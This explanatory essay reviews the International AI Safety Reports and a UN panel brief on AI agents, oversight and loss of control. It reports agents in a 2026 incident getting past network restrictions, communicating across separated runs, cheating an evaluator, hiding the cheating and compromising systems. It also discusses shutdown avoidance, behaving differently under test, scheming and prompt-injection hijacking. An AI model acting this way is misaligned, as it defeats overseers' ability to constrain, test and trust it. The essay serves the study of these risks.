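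Comparisons between models are somewhat safer. The three models with the best overall scores on HumanSightBench also scored highest for counting. A stronger model is therefore a reasonable first guess for an untested task, though its general strength does little to predict how well it will do. However, Su and colleagues found that Qwen-3.8-Max was better at reading text in images than GPT-6 Astra, the best model overall, by 62.7% to 58.0%. A company choosing an agent to read labels could have picked the wrong model from the overall ranking.

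The safest approach is to test an agent on the job itself, including the parts that seem too easy to test. This takes more tests than people might expect. Suppose a job involves many kinds of task and an agent always fails at 5% of those kinds. A company that tries 20 kinds at random has a 36% chance of finding no failures. It would need to try about 60 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

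## What the reports concluded about risk and oversight

Gaps in an agent's abilities do more damage when nobody checks its work, and this lack of checking is the main reason all three reports treat agents as risky. The Interim Report classes growing autonomy as a risk factor, meaning a condition that makes several risks more likely or more severe.

### The argument from autonomy to risk

No edition sets the argument out in steps, but passages across the three add up to this:

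1. Developers build agents to reduce human involvement.
2. With less involvement, people have fewer chances to stop an error.
3. Agents act on real systems, so their errors can do harm directly.
4. The same flaw therefore does more harm in an agent than in a chatbot.

The statement about developers is close to Bengio's wording. In 2024 he described reducing the need for human involvement and oversight as the "main purpose" of agents, because it makes AI faster and cheaper to use. Checking an agent's work also takes time, so a firm saves more if it does less of it.

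The link between fewer checks and more harm is less simple, because oversight can weaken without anyone removing a check if the people checking miss more errors. The 2025 Report refers to research on automation bias, the tendency to rely complacently on what an automated system recommends. Suppose an agent decides 1,000 refund requests a month and gets 20 wrong. An employee who examines every decision might catch 15 of the errors. If she comes to trust the agent and catches only two, 18 errors get through instead of five, even though she still examines every decision.

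The 2026 Report's case of the agent that sent a user's private image to an outside tool shows how an error can do harm directly. A chatbot without tools could have given bad advice about the image but couldn't have sent the image anywhere. A flaw in a popular product can also reach many people quickly. ChatGPT had over 100 million users within two months of its launch, as Bengio pointed out in 2024. If a product like that could also send email, a single flaw could affect a vast number of inboxes before the developer fixed it.

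The conclusion holds only if everything else is equal. An agent that makes fewer errors than the person it replaces could reduce harm overall. What an agent can access also matters as much as how closely people watch it, since a flaw in an agent that can write only to a test folder is hardly worse than the same flaw in a chatbot.

### Whether approvals, permissions and logs can restore oversight

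The main objection is that people can delegate work without giving up control of it, as managers do. Specialists have begun to describe how this would work for agents. A companion report to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) gives ten principles for managing agents' risks, including least privilege, auditability, interruptibility and human oversight.

For an agent that handles a firm's invoices, least privilege would mean giving it only the access it needs, so an agent that only reads invoices could not pay them. Auditability would require a log of its actions that someone can examine later. Interruptibility would let an employee stop it halfway through a task, and human oversight could include having a person approve each payment.

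A log helps the firm find and correct a wrong entry, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent. A stop button works only if somebody notices the problem in time. Approvals can prevent harm, but they take up employee time that the firm bought the agent to save, and automation bias makes them less effective.

Permissions are the best answer to the argument because they limit the damage even when nobody is paying attention. But they also limit what the agent can do. An agent that books travel needs a way to pay, and an agent that answers customers must be able to send messages. The firm can set a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, but it can't remove the access altogether and still get the work done.

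The 2025 Report states that several layers of defence, including both technical monitoring and human oversight, improve safety but can add costs and delays. If three independent checks each catch 90% of dangerous actions, one in 1,000 gets past all three. But if all three miss the same actions, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check. The checks could share these blind spots if they were AI systems built on the same model.

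Bengio warns that competition may lead companies to spend less on managing risks and delegate more to AI than they otherwise would. By the 2026 Report, 12 companies had published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models, but Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts remained voluntary.

The objection shows that companies can hand work to an agent without losing oversight of it. They are still likely to lose oversight in practice, because careful oversight costs money and slows the work.

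### How the list of agent risks grew

Each edition kept the earlier concerns about agents and added more specific ones:

| Edition | Risks added |
|---|---|
| Interim Report | Accidents, automated malicious use, loss of control |
| 2025 Report | Users not knowing what their agents are doing, attackers hijacking agents, complex effects when AI systems interact |
| 2026 Report | Errors spreading from one agent to others, agents with the same underlying model making the same mistakes, leaks of private data through outside tools |

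The risks in the Interim Report all follow from reduced oversight. An unsupervised agent can make a mistake that nobody stops, and a criminal can use one to automate work that would otherwise need accomplices. In 2024, Bengio wrote only that reduced oversight was "potentially" increasing the risk of accidents.

The 2025 Report's additions describe how people might lose track of agents. After an agent has worked for hours, its user may see only its final message and have little idea which files it opened or whom it contacted. An attacker can hijack an agent by planting instructions in something it reads, such as a web page, so that it works for the attacker with the user's access. Agents can also cause trouble when they deal with each other, even if each does what its owner wanted. For example, two shops' pricing agents might keep raising prices in response to each other, though neither owner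 asked for that.

The 2025 Report's section on technical challenges for policymakers begins with agents. Bengio describes them as "not well understood" and says they require special attention from policymakers, which is strong language for a publication that avoids recommending policies. He also writes that ways to manage agents' risks were only beginning to emerge. According to the chapter on jobs, disruption could be particularly severe if agents learn to complete longer sequences of tasks without supervision.

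Most of the 2026 additions concern groups of agents. They were mostly warnings about a likely problem, because there was still limited evidence of failures involving groups of agents in deployed systems.

Evidence of malicious use grew across the three reports. In 2024, Bengio found no substantial evidence that AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. In 2025, Bengio reported that researchers had built systems that found and exploited some software vulnerabilities on their own. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited AI companies' security analyses indicating that criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI tools in real attacks. These tools assisted the attackers, so the finding does not establish that agents were carrying out whole attacks alone.

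When Bengio presented the 2026 Report at a panel discussion on 20 February 2026, the moderator asked about notable changes since the previous edition. According to Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level* (2026), Bengio identified a key emerging risk in agents that work for extended periods, have access to passwords and the internet, and interact with each other. These features also make agents more useful, so the risk is hard to remove without losing some of the benefit.

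### How each edition linked autonomy to loss of control

Loss of control is the most serious and most disputed risk the reports list. The 2025 Report defines it as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. Some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others think the probability is modest but the possible harm is great enough to deserve attention.

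Autonomy matters here because an agent needs some ability to plan and act alone before it could evade control, and because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody interferes. Bengio repeats a researcher's example of a system whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if someone switches it off, so preventing shutdown would help it reach its goal, even though nobody asked it to protect itself.

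Mathematical models of idealised agents support this reasoning, but some of the main ones assume that a system is equally likely to learn any of the goals that fit its training. Developers strongly influence what a system learns, so the models do not show that real agents are likely to behave this way.

Training can still go wrong unexpectedly. In one experiment that Bengio describes, researchers rewarded a game-playing system for picking up a coin that at first always appeared in the same place. When the coin appeared elsewhere, the system ignored it and went to the old place. It had learned to go there because doing so had earned the same reward as collecting the coin. The system was far simpler than a modern agent, and Bengio found little evidence that this kind of error was a major cause of misbehaviour in general-purpose AI at the time.

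The editions used different words about loss of control, and the words describe different things:

| Edition | Wording | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | "negligible" | The risk from systems known at the time |
| 2025 Report | "modest" | Progress in abilities that could help AI evade control |
| 2026 Report | "could go undetected" | Dangerous capabilities that testers might miss before a release |

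Bengio wrote in 2025 that existing systems were still unable to undermine human control, so the first two rows do not show that the risk rose from negligible to modest in eight months. The modest progress was in certain abilities. The report lists ten of these in a table, starting with agent capabilities and including deception, persuasion and developing other AI systems. Before OpenAI released o1, an outside organisation tested it and found that it had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", which means achieving goals by evading human oversight.

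In the 2025 argument, the system would need to have such abilities and also use them against people's wishes, either because someone instructed it to or because its training had gone wrong. Bengio found mixed evidence on whether training problems would become easier or harder to fix as AI improved.

By the 2026 Report, the first ability in the 2025 table was advancing quickly. Bengio and colleagues also report that models more often distinguished tests from real use, the kind of ability the 2025 table calls situational awareness. Bengio explained the danger with a dog that learns to stay off the sofa only when its owner is at home. He presented this as a theoretical possibility for AI and wrote that the evidence did not show how likely it was. A year later, the ability to recognise tests was common enough among models to weaken the tests.

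If models can behave differently when they recognise a test, good results, including earlier ones, are weaker evidence that the models are safe. This doesn't show that the models were hiding anything dangerous, and the 2026 report's wording, "could go undetected", is appropriately cautious.

People could also lose control without any AI system working against them. The 2025 Report calls this passive loss of control: people hand over important decisions and then stop overseeing them, because the decisions are too fast or complex to follow or because they trust the system. This scenario follows most directly from the argument about autonomy, since it could arise because agents are cheap and people are busy, even if the agents have no hidden goals. Yet Bengio notes that researchers have studied it particularly little.

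### Unreliability as a hazard and a brake

The reports treat agents' unreliability as both a danger and a reason for reassurance. An agent that often makes mistakes is a hazard to anyone who leaves it unsupervised, but it is also poor at carrying out a long harmful plan, whether the plan comes from a criminal or from a fault in its training. Bengio reported in 2024 that experts saw no significant risk of losing control of existing systems because those systems had limited capabilities.

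Making agents more reliable should therefore mean fewer accidents per task, but it also makes them more useful to attackers and better able to complete long plans that nobody intended.

The number of accidents may not fall even if agents become more reliable. Suppose an agent makes errors in 2% of its tasks and its owner gives it 100 unsupervised tasks a month. It makes two errors a month. If a new version halves the error rate and the owner responds by giving it 400 tasks a month, it makes four. The owner may still be better off, because the agent completes 396 tasks correctly instead of 98.

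Agents' unreliability also does little to prevent deliberate misuse. An attacker who can try a hundred targets needs only a few successes, and may not care about failures that would make an agent useless for accounting. Unreliability hinders attackers most when a plan has many steps that all have to succeed and a failed attempt would alert someone, but longer time horizons have made it less of an obstacle even in those cases.

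### The UN panel and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported an intrusion into its systems. Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, wrote a brief about the incident.

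The UN panel is separate from the International AI Safety Reports. The UN General Assembly established the panel in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members, while the Safety Reports grew out of the Bletchley summit. The panel's findings do not need UN approval and, like the Safety Reports, do not prescribe policies. Because Bengio leads both, agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated groups.

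The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had already raised the problem in its *Preliminary Report* of July 2026. According to the panel's summary, the report's central warning was that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The news outlet Rudaw quotes the report as finding "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions".

#### What happened and what the panel concluded

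The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published in September 2026, describes what the agents did while taking part in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations. Between May and July 2026, with no human directing the individual steps, they got past network restrictions and communicated across runs that were meant to stay separate. They also cheated an evaluator, tried to hide the cheating, and compromised parts of both companies' systems.

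The panel drew on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research. METR's investigation was independent but narrow. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* explains that the investigation was meant to be brief and answer specific questions, not to look for every root cause. The events are therefore better established than their causes.

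In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio explains that three conditions came together: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. The panel's immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that agents trained with today's methods may develop their own goals, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they have done.

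The panel also concluded that stopping this incident gives no assurance that people can control more capable agents. It did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and several layers of safeguards, but made no recommendations.

#### How the brief differs from the 2026 Report

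The 2026 Report covers research on many risks up to December 2025, while the brief concentrates on one incident that happened months later. In that incident, agents affected the systems of a company that was not running the test, which gave the panel a kind of evidence that the Safety Reports had largely lacked. In 2025, Bengio wrote that researchers had studied hard-to-detect misalignment mainly in artificial settings.

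But one incident can't show how common such behaviour is. These agents were training for cybersecurity work, so they had more relevant skills and more reason to look for weaknesses than an agent that books meetings.

The panel also defines loss of control differently, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The incident was not a loss of control under the 2025 Report's definition, because people stopped the agents and so had a way to regain control. It is harder to classify under the panel's definition, because the restrictions failed to constrain the agents. The panel presents the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control.

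#### Whether misalignment is the right explanation

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the panel focused too much on the agents and too little on the company that built and ran them. In their view, the system "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that its developers made harmful shortcuts the logical route by giving it a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing few limits.

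This overlaps with misalignment more than it appears to. The 2025 Report defines misalignment as an AI system's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. A system that pursues a badly chosen goal too effectively fits that definition, even if it has no mind or malice. The panel also acknowledged the security failures that Tucker and colleagues emphasise.

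They make a stronger case against the panel's language, quoting its statement that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. The panel explains elsewhere that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" suggests a motive that an agent's recorded output can't establish. Such wording can also draw attention away from the people who decided what access the agents had.

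The practical disagreement is about remedies. Tucker and colleagues want more weight on corporate liability, which would give companies a reason to prevent such incidents without anyone having to settle how likely a catastrophe is. The panel also discusses liability, but says it raises difficult questions about what caused the harm, what counts as reasonable care, and losses too large for one firm to cover. Bengio had already written in 2024 that tracing harm from AI back to the people responsible is very challenging.

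The incident partly supports both sides of the dispute about permissions and logs. OpenAI had restricted the agents' network access and separated their runs, and both measures failed, so it is not enough for controls to exist. But if basic security practices were missing, the incident doesn't show that well-built controls would also have failed.
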